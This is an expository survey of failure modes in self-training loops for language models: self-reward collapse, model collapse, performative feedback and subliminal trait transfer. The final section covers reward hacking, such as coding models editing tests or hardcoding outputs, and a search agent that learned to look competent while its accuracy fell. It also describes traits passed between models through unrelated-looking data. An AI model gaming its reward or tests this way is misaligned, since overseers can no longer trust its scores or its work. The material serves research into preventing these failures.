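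The self-assigned reward jumped just as test accuracy collapsed, so anyone watching only the reward would have thought training was improving. The model had begun to write nearly random tokens followed by the same final answer, almost regardless of the question.

### Why a constant answer earns full marks

Let p(a | q) be the probability that the model gives answer a to question q. With enough samples, the vote picks the most probable answer, so the average reward is

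max over a of p(a | q)

This equals 1 if the model always gives the same answer to q, right or wrong. A model that answered every question correctly would earn 1 on each, and so would a model that always answered "12". Both are optimal under this reward because 1 is the maximum, and a model can learn to always answer "12" without learning any mathematics.

That makes collapse possible, but it doesn't explain why training leads there. He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, worked out what happens to a single question. If p is the probability of the majority answer and β is the strength of the penalty for drifting from the current policy, the best policy for one round of voting has

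p_new = p e^(1/β) / (p e^(1/β) + 1 − p)

so the odds of the majority answer grow by a factor of e^(1/β). A real training step goes only part of the way. If each step doubled the odds, an answer that started at 40% would pass 95% after five steps. The model becomes certain of whatever it already favoured, which researchers call sharpening. When He and colleagues trained a small model on 25 problems one at a time, using its confidence as the reward, its preferred answer went from wrong to right on two problems and from right to wrong on one. On the other 22, training only made it more confident.

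Sharpening should leave each question with its own favourite answer, so it doesn't explain why one answer takes over everywhere. Ding (2026), in *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement*, traces this to the weights that all questions share. In a simplified model with N yes-or-no questions, the log-odds of "yes" on question i are

zᵢ = uᵢ + λv

where uᵢ affects only that question, v affects all of them, and λ sets how strongly. The shared part v might be a liking for a particular number. With three votes per question, the average push towards "yes" is

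F(p) = p(1 − p)(2p − 1)

Suppose the model gives "yes" a 60% probability on half the questions and 40% on the other half. The pushes are +0.048 and −0.048, which cancel. If random variation then raises every probability by two percentage points, the pushes become +0.057 and −0.039, so v moves further towards "yes". The effect reverses once the model's confidence passes about 79%. With probabilities of 90% and 10%, for example, a small nudge towards "yes" makes v move back.

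Training is therefore a race between each question becoming confident and the shared drift taking over. Each uᵢ gets only 1/N of the training, while v gets a contribution from every question, so adding questions gives the drift more time. In Ding's simulations, collapse set in at roughly

N = 2.6 / (λ² ln[0.096 / F(p)])

where p is the initial confidence and 0.096 is the largest value of F. With λ = 0.1, that is about 370 questions if the model starts 60% confident and about 1,900 if it starts 70% confident.

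Experiments with language models show a similar dependence on training set size. He et al. found that 600 steps of majority-vote training were stable with 32 or 128 problems but led to reward hacking with 512 or more. Ding also tested the mechanism on a small transformer that compared sums of digits. A design with no shared direction never collapsed, but collapse returned when a shared direction was added back. Forecasts made from the network before reward training were less successful. In 71% of cases, they correctly predicted whether most runs would collapse, and nearly all the errors were missed collapses.

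### Attempts to prevent the collapse

Shafayat and colleagues tried three remedies. Stopping early worked well, because accuracy peaked at about the same step on every test, and true answers to 1% of the problems were enough to find that step. They also took the votes once, from the starting model, and kept those labels throughout. This was much more stable than SRT, because the model could no longer raise its reward by changing the labels, and about as accurate. Finally, they trained on only the third of the problems where the starting model's answers agreed most. Reward hacking did not appear in three passes through this easier set, and accuracy was comparable to that from training on the full set with true answers.

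Training on a very small set of questions is also fairly safe. Once all the answers to a question agree, their advantage is zero and the question stops changing the weights. Shafayat and colleagues suggest that this is why training on a test's 30 problems, without the answers, didn't cause a collapse. More surprisingly, He and colleagues improved a model's scores on other problems by training it on 32 where nearly all the majority votes were wrong. Their explanation is that sharpening spreads to other questions, where the model's favourite answer may be right.

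Tuning the algorithm mostly delayed collapse. He and colleagues varied the main settings for five kinds of self-derived reward, and nearly every combination eventually got worse. The most stable combination lasted about 1,000 steps. Rewarding the probability of the whole text led to very short answers, because each extra token lowers that probability, while rewarding low average uncertainty led to repetition. Across seven models, those that took longer to collapse also gained more from later training on true answers, so the time until collapse was still a useful measurement.

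Ding tried rewarding variety in the answers pooled across questions. This stopped the small transformer from giving one constant answer, but its accuracy still fell to chance because its answers followed another pattern unrelated to the task. *SpeCal* (2026) leaves the self-derived reward unchanged and adjusts how much training relies on each advantage computed from it.

### Judging free text

A vote needs short answers that a program can compare, so it can't score an essay. In *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024) had the model judge its own responses instead. The model writes several responses to an instruction, scores them, and learns from pairs of higher- and lower-scored ones. The updated model then writes and judges the next round.

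The training method, direct preference optimization (DPO), minimises

−log σ(β log[π(y⁺)/π₀(y⁺)] − β log[π(y⁻)/π₀(y⁻)])

where y⁺ is the preferred response, y⁻ is the rejected one, π₀ is a fixed reference model and σ converts any number to one between 0 and 1. The loss falls as y⁺ gains probability relative to y⁻. After three rounds, Llama 2 70B beat Claude 2, Gemini Pro and an early GPT-4 on AlpacaEval 2.0, a benchmark in which another language model compares responses.

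The model uses the same weights to write and judge answers, so every update to one role changes the other, and nothing outside the model keeps the standard fixed. *Why Self-Rewarding Works* (2026) analyses a simple case in which a response's score is its log-probability under the current model. If training fits these scores exactly, each round squares the odds between two responses, so a mild preference of 3 to 2 becomes about 26 to 1 after three rounds without any new evidence. The survey by Chen and colleagues describes this danger as a self-confirming loop, in which rewards tied to confidence favour the mistakes that the model is surest about.

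Yuan and colleagues found that their model's judging improved along with its writing. *Meta-Rewarding Language Models* (2024) argues that earlier self-rewarding methods soon stop improving because they train the model's responses more than its judging. It adds a step in which the model judges its own judgements and is trained on the results. This raised Llama-3-8B-Instruct's win rate on AlpacaEval 2 from 22.9% to 39.4%. Since a language model also scores that benchmark, some of the gain could come from preferences that the two judges share. *Process-based Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2025) narrows the judge's task to comparing individual steps of a mathematical solution.

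### How close self-made labels come to true ones

*On the Generalization Gap in Self-Evolving Language Model Reasoning* (Qi, Baby and colleagues, 2026) compared a model's own labels with true ones on Knights and Knaves puzzles. Each person either always tells the truth or always lies, and the solver must work out who does which. Every puzzle has exactly one solution, and puzzles with more people are harder.

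The model wrote several solutions to each puzzle and judged each one several times. If a large enough share of the verdicts agreed, the solution became a good or bad example for DPO, and otherwise the researchers discarded it. For comparison, they had a program label the solutions using the true answers. Training used puzzles with two or three people, and the tests had two to eight. These are the best results for Gemma 3 with 4 billion parameters:

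| Labels used in each round | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| No training | 31.0% |
| Own | 40.7% |
| Own, own | 43.3% |
| Own, own, own | 44.1% |
| True | 46.6% |
| Own, true | 53.2% |
| Own, own, true | 52.6% |

After one round of training on its own labels, the model gained 2.6 points from a second such round, but 12.5 points from a round with true labels. In another experiment, where the second round used puzzles with four or five people, the model's own labels could replace true ones in the first round but not in the second. Training on its own labels and then on true ones gave 53.3%, the same as true labels in both rounds, while the reverse order gave at most 48.0%.

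Gemma 3 12B, the largest model trained, came closer to the gain from true labels. It also criticised and revised its solutions, and learned to prefer the corrected version to the one it had rejected. Its accuracy rose from 47.5% to 52.8%, which was 87% of the gain from a round of training on true labels (47.5% to 53.6%). The same method did not improve the 1-billion-parameter model, which often turned right solutions into wrong ones.

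Training a model on its own labels hardly changed the share of puzzles it could solve at least once in 32 attempts. Qi and colleagues conclude that the training mainly made existing abilities more reliable. The gains were much smaller on open-ended mathematics problems, where the judge had to assess proofs and other free-form answers.

### Does improvement follow the quality of the signal?

The ranking of signals in Chen and colleagues' survey has four levels:

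| Signal, strongest first | Example | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Formal verifier | Proof checker | Works only on formal statements |
| Execution feedback | Software tests | Wrong code can pass the tests |
| Learned judge | Reward model, or a language model asked to judge | Limited by the judge's competence, and open to exploitation |
| Unaided self-assessment | Confidence, or agreement among answers | Favours confident mistakes |

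The survey calls the link between stronger signals and stronger self-improvement a qualitative pattern, not a measured law.

Experiments that change only the signal mostly support the ranking. On DAPO, training with true answers kept working for longer than training with the majority vote, and on the logic puzzles, true labels worked better than self-made ones. He and colleagues also compared two signals from within the model, on a game in which players combine given numbers to reach a target. Rewarding expressions that the model judged to have reached the target worked much better than rewarding its confidence. The model's judgements became less accurate around step 200, as it learned to exploit them, but their accuracy then recovered. A model's judgement can therefore be a good signal when the task is easy to check, as sums are.

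The ranking seems to predict how long improvement lasts better than how quickly it begins, since SRT initially improved about as fast as training on true answers. Stability also depends on more than the type of signal. Votes from the frozen starting model were also a form of self-assessment, but they caused much less trouble than votes from the changing model. Even a sound verifier doesn't guarantee stability. The survey describes programming models whose accuracy rose and then collapsed, sometimes almost to zero, even though a real check scored every answer.

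Comparing separate systems can even reverse the ranking, putting self-grading ahead of feedback from running code. Qi and colleagues tested a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on its own verdicts, which solved 51.5% of a set of hard mathematics problems. Two Absolute Zero models, trained on the results of running Python code, solved 32.8% and 40.1%. But the self-graded model started from an instruction-tuned version that already solved 49.7%, so most of the difference existed before it trained on its own verdicts.

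### Making a model's judgement more useful

Models can be trained to judge answers if the true answers are available. In self-verification experiments by Chen and colleagues, models trained this way became about as good at solving problems as models trained to solve them directly. An answer key made it possible to put equal numbers of right and wrong solutions in each training batch, so a model that always replied "correct" would have earned only half the available reward.

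Motwani and colleagues trained a model to write short stories and give health advice without using an answer key. A frozen copy of the starting model compared every pair of responses to a prompt, using written criteria such as plot quality. Each response's reward was the share of its comparisons it won. Every comparison has one winner and one loser, so the average reward is always one half. The model can't raise that average by making its answers agree, as it can when a majority vote sets the reward.

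The model can still learn to exploit the judge's preferences. When the model was trained on one criterion at a time, scores on that criterion kept rising, but overall story quality peaked after about 100 steps. The remedy was to add a new criterion every 100 steps and give it half the total weight. A 4-billion-parameter model trained this way kept improving for more than 1,000 steps, and three professional annotators preferred its stories to the original model's 70.5% of the time. With a fixed list of criteria and absolute scores, the reward kept rising while story quality levelled off.

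On HealthBench, a test of health conversations, the new method raised the score by 14.6%, compared with 8.3% for the fixed list. The judge didn't need the correct answers, but it still relied on standards set by people. Motwani and colleagues built their 13 health criteria from the benchmark's own marking guides, so part of the gain may come from training on what the test rewards.

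## When repeated training on a model's own output degrades it, and what keeps it stable

Some training loops have no reward, not even one the model assigns itself. A developer may retrain a model on text that an earlier version wrote, or on records of a world that the earlier version's predictions have changed. Nothing in such a loop favours good output over bad, so small errors can build up over successive rounds unless outside information keeps correcting them.

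### Model collapse

The best-known demonstration is *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, 2024). The paper defines "model collapse" as a decline over successive models, each trained on data that its predecessors generated. In early collapse, a model loses information about rare cases in the original data. In late collapse, its output barely resembles that data and usually has much less variety.

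Researchers fine-tuned OPT-125M, a small language model from Meta, on Wikipedia text. The model then wrote a continuation for every 64-token passage, and the next model was trained on those continuations. This was repeated for nine generations. The researchers measured each model's perplexity on real text, which is roughly the number of equally likely tokens the model is choosing among. The first model scored 34. Later models trained only on generated text scored 20 to 28 points higher, which is worse. When a random tenth of the original data was kept in every round, the models got only slightly worse, though they also made ten passes through their data instead of five. By the ninth generation of one run, a prompt about medieval church towers produced a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours.

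Rare cases go first because a finite sample misses some of them. Suppose a fact appears in one sentence out of 1,000, and the model writes 1,000 sentences. The chance that none of them contains the fact is

(1 − 1/1000)¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 37%

If the next model learns exactly the frequencies in its data, it gives any fact missing from that data a probability of zero and can never pass it on. After enough repetitions, only one output remains, and each output's chance of being the one that remains equals its original probability.

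Something similar happens to a bell curve when each generation estimates the mean and variance from 100 numbers and then draws 100 new ones from the fitted curve. The estimates are right on average, but errors in the variance multiply across generations, so a rise of 10% followed by a fall of 10% leaves 99% of the original variance. The typical variance halves about every 69 generations.

Real models have two more sources of error. The network may be unable to represent the data exactly, and training may not find the best fit. Shumailov and colleagues probably sped up the collapse by generating text with beam search, which looks for highly probable continuations and so leaves out unusual wording before any retraining. But penalising repetition made the later models even worse, so repetitive text was not the whole cause.

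### Keeping the old data

In the experiment that kept no original data, each generation's text replaced the text before it. Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, argue that data on the web accumulate instead. They trained small language models of 9 to 125 million parameters on a collection of simple children's stories. Each model wrote a new collection of the same size, and the next model was trained from scratch on either that collection alone or the original stories and all the generated ones so far.

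The error on held-out original stories rose over the generations with replacement, but stayed level or fell with accumulation. The "real" data in this experiment were machine-made too, since GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had written the original stories, but they mattered because they came from outside the loop.

Accumulation also gives later models more data, but that doesn't explain the result. When the researchers let the amount of generated text grow at the same rate and left out the originals, the models still got worse, only more slowly. A simplified linear model gives the same ordering. If the first generation's error is 1, the errors add up as follows:

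| Training data for each generation | Error added by generation i | Total after 10 | Total after 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latest output, fixed amount | 1 | 10 | 100 |
| Latest output, growing amount | 1/i | 2.9 | 5.2 |
| Everything so far | 1/i² | 1.5 | 1.6 |

When data accumulates across generations, the newest batch makes up 1/i of the data at generation i, so its noise moves the fitted model only 1/i as far and adds only 1/i² as much squared error. The sum 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.64, so the total error stays bounded however many generations follow.

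Accumulation does not always prevent degradation. In a model of molecular shapes, it kept the error nearly constant over eight generations, but in a model of faces the error still rose slowly, and details such as glasses disappeared. *Screening Collapse under Recursive Synthetic Data* (2026) notes that stability also depends on how good the first model is, how much real data remains and how the sample size changes, and that accumulation works only under certain mathematical conditions.

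Outside information can also come from labels. In *Learning from Synthetic Data without Model Collapse in Iterative Instruction Tuning* (2026), a pipeline generates new questions aimed at the current model's weaknesses, and a strong labeller supplies verified answers. Each round fine-tunes the same base model on all the data collected so far, so errors in one round's weights don't carry over directly into the next.

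### Performative prediction

In performative prediction, a model influences its future data without generating any of it. A forecast can help make itself true. When a site predicts that people will watch a video, it displays the video prominently, and people watch it partly for that reason. A forecast can also make itself false, as when a navigation app predicts that a road will be clear and sends so many drivers there that it fills up. Writing on the problem goes back to economic forecasting in the 1920s, and Perdomo and colleagues gave it its current mathematical form in 2020.

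A model is *performatively stable* if retraining on the data it causes produces the same model. It is *performatively optimal* if no other model would do better on the data that model would cause than this one does on its own. A stable model may not be optimal, because retraining never compares models on the different data each would cause.

Earlier theory showed that retraining settles down when the model's influence is small. Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, asks what happens when it is large. His example is a site that predicts how long people will watch each video. Let f* be the video's quality, which the model doesn't influence, and let f(t) be the model's prediction in round t. Hardt calls f* the stable signal. Average watch time is then

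m = a f* + b f(t)

where a is the strength of quality and b the strength of the model's own influence. The site chooses the next prediction f to minimise the average of

(f − Y)² + d f²

where Y is the actual watch time and d is a penalty on large predictions. Setting the derivative to zero gives 2(f − m) + 2df = 0, so f = m/(1 + d), and therefore

f(t+1) = (a f* + b f(t)) / (1 + d)

A prediction stays the same from round to round if f = a f* / (1 + d − b). Subtracting this fixed point from both sides of the update shows that each round multiplies the distance to it by b/(1 + d). If b is positive, retraining therefore converges when b is less than 1 + d, and otherwise converges only if it starts at the fixed point.

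Suppose a = 0.1, and there are two videos, a good one with quality 1 and a poor one with quality 0. The first model has them the wrong way round and predicts 0 for the good video and 1 for the poor one. Each cell gives the prediction for the good video, then the poor one:

| Influence and penalty | Start | Round 1 | Round 7 | Round 20 | Long run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| b = 0.9, d = 0 | 0, 1 | 0.10, 0.90 | 0.52, 0.48 | 0.88, 0.12 | 1, 0 |
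| b = 1.5, d = 0 | 0, 1 | 0.10, 1.50 | 3.2, 17.1 | 665, 3,325 | No limit |
| b = 1.5, d = 1 | 0, 1 | 0.05, 0.75 | 0.17, 0.13 | 0.20, 0.00 | 0.2, 0 |

With b = 0.9 and no penalty, the model's influence is nine times as strong as quality's, but the predictions still converge to f*. The original mistake shrinks by a tenth each round while quality keeps contributing, so the good video is ahead after seven rounds.

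With b = 1.5 and no penalty, each round amplifies the previous predictions, including their errors. The predictions grow without limit, and the prediction for the poor video stays about five times as high as for the good video. Adding a penalty of d = 1 halves each new prediction. The predictions then converge to 0.2 f*, which is far too low as an estimate of quality but ranks the videos correctly.

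Developers usually add such a penalty to help a model generalise from limited data, but here it also limits how strongly the model's own influence feeds back. If only the ranking matters, a site can instead rescale the whole set of predictions to a fixed overall magnitude after every round. Hardt proves that this recovers the right direction for any positive b, unless the first model points in exactly the opposite direction, though convergence is slow when b is much larger than a.

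A site can also use retraining to work out how strong the influence is. In the last row of the table, the poor video's prediction goes from 1 to 0.75 to 0.5625. The second change is 0.75 times the first, and since that ratio equals b/(1 + d), b must be 1.5. Once the site knows b, it can calculate the stable signal after two rounds, without waiting for convergence.

The basic version of the result assumes that influence is proportional to the prediction and equally strong for every video. If b varies between videos, each prediction still converges under a large enough penalty, but the predictions can rank the videos in the wrong order. For example, with a = 0.1 and d = 1, the prediction converges to 0.07 for a video of quality 1 with b = 0.5, and to 0.25 for a video of quality 0.5 with b = 1.8. The theory also assumes that data is unlimited, that the fit is exact in every round, and that the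 site keeps showing every video to somebody.

Most importantly, part of the outcome has to be outside the model's influence. If recommendations change what people like, f* itself moves, and convergence no longer means that the model has found what people originally wanted.

### Mixtures of real and generated text

The same equation describes a language model that trains on a mixture of human text and its own. Let P* be the distribution of the next token in human text, P(t) the model's distribution in round t, and λ the share of generated text. A model that fits its data exactly becomes

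P(t+1) = (1 − λ)P* + λP(t)

so a = 1 − λ, b = λ and d = 0. The model's distance from P* shrinks by a factor of λ each round. With 10% fresh human text, less than a tenth of the original error is left after 22 rounds. The human share can even shrink over time, as long as the shares add up to infinity over endless rounds.

With no human text, λ = 1 and the model never changes, which seems to contradict model collapse. The difference is that Hardt assumes unlimited text, so no rare case goes missing. Suppose each round also adds an independent random error with variance s. The total variance v then follows

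v(t+1) = λ²v(t) + s

and settles at s/(1 − λ²). That is about 5 times s with 10% human text and 50 times s with 1%. With none, it grows without limit. A small share of human text therefore keeps the error bounded but may leave it large. This fits the argument in *Preventing Model Collapse* (2026) that small, fixed proportions of real data are not enough, and that preventing collapse takes more human data than earlier work implied.

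Keeping every earlier round's data protects a model from new noise, but it also preserves the first model's mistakes. If human text makes up a share r of each round's additions and all data are kept, the original error falls roughly as t⁻ʳ, where t is the number of rounds. With r = 10%, halving the error means multiplying the number of rounds by about 1,000. Training only on the latest mixture would halve it in seven rounds. Gerstgrasser and colleagues added no outside data after the start of their experiments, so accumulation could stop the models from getting worse but provided no new information to correct them.

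### A model that trains on its own text as it writes

Each round of these loops takes months if it requires a new model, but a model that updates its weights while in use can complete a round every few seconds. Luo and colleagues tested models that took a training step after writing each chunk of text. Keeping those updates made the models worse at predicting human text. In the 125M and 760M models, nearly all of this harm disappeared when a frozen model wrote the text instead.

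Over the first 8,000 generated tokens, models that kept their updates did about as well as models that discarded them, so a short test would have missed the later harm. The harm also occurred with Adam, a standard training algorithm, so it doesn't depend on the special update method these models use. When Qwen3-4B was trained with Adam, keeping the updates from its own text worsened prediction by 1.23 nats, while the same procedure on real text improved it by 0.17 nats. With a learning rate one-tenth as large, the harm was too small to distinguish from zero.

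How far the weights moved doesn't explain the damage. In a comparison at the smallest model size, the closed-loop model moved the least from its starting weights but ended up writing almost entirely repetitive text. A learner trained on a frozen model's text moved further, and one trained on real text moved furthest and improved.

To isolate the effect of a single update, Luo and colleagues made two copies of a model and kept the update in only one. On average, that copy was better at predicting the chunk it had just trained on but worse at predicting the next human passage. In the closed loop, one update raised the loss on the human passage by 0.006 nats near the start and 0.113 near the end. Most of the late damage came from a few streams of text. When other models trained on saved passages from 24 streams, every case in which keeping the updates raised the loss by more than half a nat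 came from the same four streams.

Real text can interrupt the process. In a separate set of eight long books, the closed loop cost the 125M model 1.19 nats. The researchers then replaced some of the 105 generated chunks with human-written ones:

| Human-written chunks | Arrangement | Longest run of the model's own chunks | Harm remaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 105 | 100% |
| 5 | Evenly spaced | 17 | 87% |
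| 11 | Evenly spaced | 8 | 37% |
| 21 | Evenly spaced | 4 | 7% |
| 33 | Evenly spaced | 3 | 6% |
| 33 | In bursts | 12 | 60% |

The same 33 chunks removed 94% of the harm when evenly spaced, but only 40% when they came in bursts. Hardt's formula for mixtures doesn't predict this difference, because the remaining error in it is the product of the generated shares in every round, which doesn't depend on their order. In the experiment, each further update did more harm as the loop continued, so a long run without real text did more damage than several short ones.

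### Checking an update before keeping it

Simple changes to how a model generates text or stores updates helped only partly. Penalising repetition reduced the harm in the smallest model from 3.01 to 0.88 nats. Resetting the weights every eight chunks reduced it to 0.17 nats, but removed more than half the benefit of learning from real text.

Luo and colleagues therefore propose testing each update on text that played no part in it, a method they call Settlement:

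1. The model computes an update from the latest chunk and applies it to a temporary copy.
2. The current model and the copy both predict the same passage of independent real text.
3. The model keeps the update only if the copy predicts the passage at least as well.

With this check, the final difference from a model that discarded all its self-written updates was 0.07 nats at 125M and −0.02 nats at 760M. Neither difference was distinguishable from zero. On a stream of only real text, Settlement kept 89 of 113 updates and did slightly better than keeping them all.

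On the generated streams, however, Settlement kept only 22 of 936 updates at 125M and 18 of 312 at 760M. It prevented harm mostly by rejecting updates from the model's own text. If that text can be identified, rejecting all updates from it is simpler and worked slightly better. Settlement had a clear advantage only when at least 39% of the labels marking text as real or generated were wrong.

The check is more useful for an agent, because all the actions it learns from are its own. In WebShop, a simulated online shop, Settlement used the task's reward to decide which updates to keep, and kept 10 of 180 blocks. The agent completed 18.5% of the shopping tasks exactly with Settlement, compared with 10.5% in the closed loop and 16.0% with no self-written updates. In a simulation of household tasks, two of three closed-loop runs ended up completing none of the 134 unseen tasks, while the runs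 with Settlement completed 88% to 94%. The WebShop gain over no self-written updates is small and comes from five runs, so the evidence that the check prevents damage is stronger than the evidence that it finds useful updates.

### Subliminal learning

Generated data can also change a model without making it noticeably worse. In 2025 Cloud and colleagues reported that a language model can pass on a trait to another model through data that seem unrelated to the trait. They called this subliminal learning. In their main experiment, they instructed a "teacher" model to love owls and had it continue lists of numbers. They discarded any answer that contained anything but numbers. They then used the remaining answers to fine-tune a "student", a copy of the same model without the instruction. The student became more likely to name the owl as its favourite animal.

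They also gave a theoretical reason, which applies when the two models start from the same weights. Suppose the teacher's weights differ from the student's by a small change v. On any input, the teacher's output then differs by about Jv, where the matrix J describes how the output responds to the weights. A small training step towards the teacher's output changes the student's weights in proportion to JᵀJv. The part of this step that lies along v is proportional to

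vᵀJᵀJv = |Jv|² ≥ 0

So the step never moves the student away from the teacher's change, whatever the input is about. The calculation doesn't show that any particular trait will appear. The guarantee also no longer holds if the student starts from different weights, because its J is then different.

Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, found that the teacher's instruction shifts its internal activity in a roughly constant direction, and that training on the teacher's numbers produces a similar shift in the student. Removing this shift from the teacher while it wrote the numbers removed nearly all of the effect. The same direction affects both what a model writes about animals and which numbers it writes, so a model can learn it from one and show it in the other.

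### When does a trait pass on?

Traits usually transfer through numbers most strongly between copies of one model, but the teacher and student don't need to share a starting point. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, trained many students on numbers from teachers with a favourite animal and compared them with control students. Among small Pythia models, 97% of the students that shared the teacher's original model gave that animal a higher probability than any control did, and the median gain in this group was 35 percentage points. When teacher and student differed in both starting weights and the order of their pretraining data, 19% beat every control, by a median of 0.8 points. Traits also passed between models of different sizes and architectures, though the strongest transfers between different Pythia models often came after long training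 that damaged the student's language ability.

A teacher model can pass on more by grading a student's text than by writing the student's training data. In on-policy distillation, one of the methods that Li and colleagues compared with DAgger, the student writes the text and the teacher supplies its own probabilities for each next token. Here, a preference for bears passed from teacher to student in 26 of 30 pairs of different models, and transfer was not consistently stronger between copies of the same model. This transfer is easier to explain than transfer through teacher-written data, because the student receives the teacher's probabilities for animal words even if the text never mentions an animal. Leaving those words out of the calculation sharply reduced the transfer.

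The training settings matter just as much. Many developers fine-tune a model by freezing its weights and training a small adapter, whose *rank* limits how many directions it can change. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) found that transfer peaked at intermediate ranks and vanished when they trained all the weights. They concluded that the adapters caused the transfer. In *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026) showed that the peak came from using the same learning rate for every rank. When each rank had a suitable learning rate, the lowest ranks transferred the trait most strongly. After training on 25,800 number sequences from a cat-loving teacher, a student with a rank-1 adapter chose the cat 87% of the time, compared with 3% when all the weights were trained.

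Training all the weights on 500,000 different sequences also transferred the preference strongly. Repeating a small set of examples was much less effective than adding new ones. Feng and colleagues suggest that a student with little data and many adjustable weights can memorise the examples, while limits on the weights or a larger dataset favour a simpler solution, in this case the teacher's bias. The same reasoning explains why penalising changes to the weights strengthened transfer.

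A trait learned from a teacher model may appear only when the prompt resembles those used in training. Nief and colleagues trained a student on numbers from a teacher that favored wolves, with a standard instruction at the start of every example. When the test included the same instruction, the best adapter named the wolf 50% of the time. Without it, the rate fell to 13%, close to the original model's 9%. A test that omits the usual instruction could therefore miss a trait that users would see.

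Some traits also pass on more readily than others, and some models are more susceptible. Blank and colleagues found that a trait was unlikely to pass to the student if adding the corresponding direction to the original model's activity didn't produce that trait. Preferences for raccoons, rabbits, giraffes and frogs were not produced this way and did not pass on. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) reports that students also come to favour traits similar to the teacher's, sometimes more than the teacher's own. *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models* (2026) confirmed the original effect but found essentially none in Ministral, one of the models tested.

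It is less clear which feature of the numbers carries the trait. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) cites earlier findings that shuffling the numbers destroys the signal, which suggests their order matters. But when Tang and colleagues drew each number independently, matching only how often the teacher used it, the new sequences kept 40% to 92% of the effect in Pythia models and 5% to 36% in OLMo models.

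Training each new model on its predecessor's output, starting from the same base model, creates favourable conditions for this kind of transfer. Deleting every mention of a trait won't necessarily stop the transfer, and a check like Settlement probably wouldn't either, since a model can predict ordinary text well and still have an unwanted preference. In experiments by Feng and colleagues, penalties and larger datasets, which can stabilise other loops, strengthened the transfer. Most of this research concerns simple preferences such as a favourite animal, and Feng and colleagues consider it an open question which more complex behaviours can be passed on this way.

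## Reward hacking: how training spreads behaviour that scores well for the wrong reason

Training reinforces behaviour that the reward scores highly, so the results depend on how good the reward is. Reward hacking is when a model scores well without doing what the designers wanted. For example, a coding model may edit the tests instead of fixing the program, or write code that recognises the test inputs and returns the expected outputs.

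A fixed dataset can contain such tricks too. If 1% of its solutions are cheats, a model that predicts the dataset well will cheat about 1% of the time, and more training on the same data won't raise that figure. In a closed loop, the rate rises from there, because every cheat that earns a reward makes cheating more common in the next round's data.

### How fast a hack can spread

Each round of retraining on successes, the method that repaired the card player's opening move, multiplies the odds of one behaviour over another by the ratio of their success rates. This holds whether the successes are real or the verifier wrongly accepts them.

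Suppose a hack always earns the reward and honest work earns it half the time. The odds of hacking then double every round. A model that hacks 1% of the time starts with odds of 1 to 99, and after seven rounds they are 128 to 99. If the hack never solves the actual task, training goes like this:

| Rounds of retraining | Share of attempts that hack | Average reward | Share of tasks really solved |
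|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 0.51 | 50% |
| 3 | 7% | 0.54 | 46% |
| 5 | 24% | 0.62 | 38% |
| 7 | 56% | 0.78 | 22% |
| 10 | 91% | 0.96 | 4% |

The reward rises while the model gets worse at the task, much as it did when Self-Rewarded Training collapsed.

*What Broke & Why* (2026) describes a training run for a model that answered questions by searching for evidence. The reward added up separate points for a correct answer, for searching, for citations that looked well grounded and for the right format. By step 1,000 the model had learned to look like a good research agent and its reward was about 0.50, but the share of its answers that exactly matched the reference had fallen from 26.8% to 19.9%. Training collapsed again after the engineers doubled the maximum answer length, and they concluded that the structure of the reward was at fault.

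How long a hack takes to reach half of all attempts depends on how often it starts and how well honest work does. If x is the starting share and s is the success rate of honest work, the number of rounds is

ln((1 − x)/x) / ln(1/s)

rounded up. This gives:

| Success rate of honest work | Rounds, starting from 1% | Rounds, starting from one in a million |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 44 | 132 |
| 50% | 7 | 20 |
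| 10% | 2 | 6 |

Making a hack ten thousand times rarer only triples the number of rounds. Task difficulty matters more, because a hack has the largest advantage when the model can rarely succeed honestly. If a task is impossible as written, perhaps because a test contains a mistake, the hack is the only behaviour the reward can strengthen.

However, training can't strengthen a hack that the model never tries. DeepSeek's R1-Zero wrote 512 answers per training step. A hack that the model tried in 1% of answers would almost certainly appear in the first step, while one that it tried once in a million answers would appear about five times in the whole run of 5.3 million.

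Honest work may also improve during training, which shrinks the hack's advantage. But if honest work catches up, both behaviours earn the full reward, so the odds stop changing. A hack that has reached 56% by then stays at 56%.

### What real training changes

Real training doesn't refit a model exactly to its successes. It takes small steps, and their size depends on the algorithm. Consider a policy with a single adjustable number z, the logarithm of the odds of hacking. If x is the resulting chance of a hack, the average reward is x + (1 − x)s. Its slope with respect to z is

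x(1 − x)(1 − s)

When x is small, the slope is small too, because the model rarely tries the hack and so rarely learns that it works. The slope at 1% is about a twenty-fifth of the slope at 50%. If training follows this slope, going from 1% to 2% takes nearly half as long as going from 1% to 50%. A hack can therefore look harmless for a long time and then spread quickly.

Training on one answer also changes the probability of others, because the same weights produce them all. *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* (2026) derives an equation for how one training step changes an answer's probability. As in the retraining rule, the change is proportional to the probability the answer already has. It also depends on the advantages of other answers, including answers to other questions, each weighted by how strongly a change in that answer carries over to this one. A final term accounts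 for the random sampling of questions and answers in the batch. Because changes carry over between answers, a trick that earns a reward on one problem can become more likely on problems where the model has never tried it.

Practice can also make a hack more effective. *Select and Improve* (2026) distinguishes strategy selection, in which reinforcement learning matches problems to ways of reasoning the model already has, from strategy improvement, in which it makes those ways of reasoning work better. In its experiments, selection produced rapid gains but relied on varied reasoning in the earlier training data, while improvement appeared only when the practice problems were hard enough. The retraining rule describes only selection. If a hack passes the tests half the time at first but every time after practice, its advantage grows as it spreads.

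### Predicting which behaviours will spread

Population biologists have a standard equation for growth of this kind. In the *replicator equation*, xᵢ is the share of type i in a population, fᵢ is its fitness, and f̄ is the average fitness:

dxᵢ/dt = xᵢ(fᵢ − f̄)

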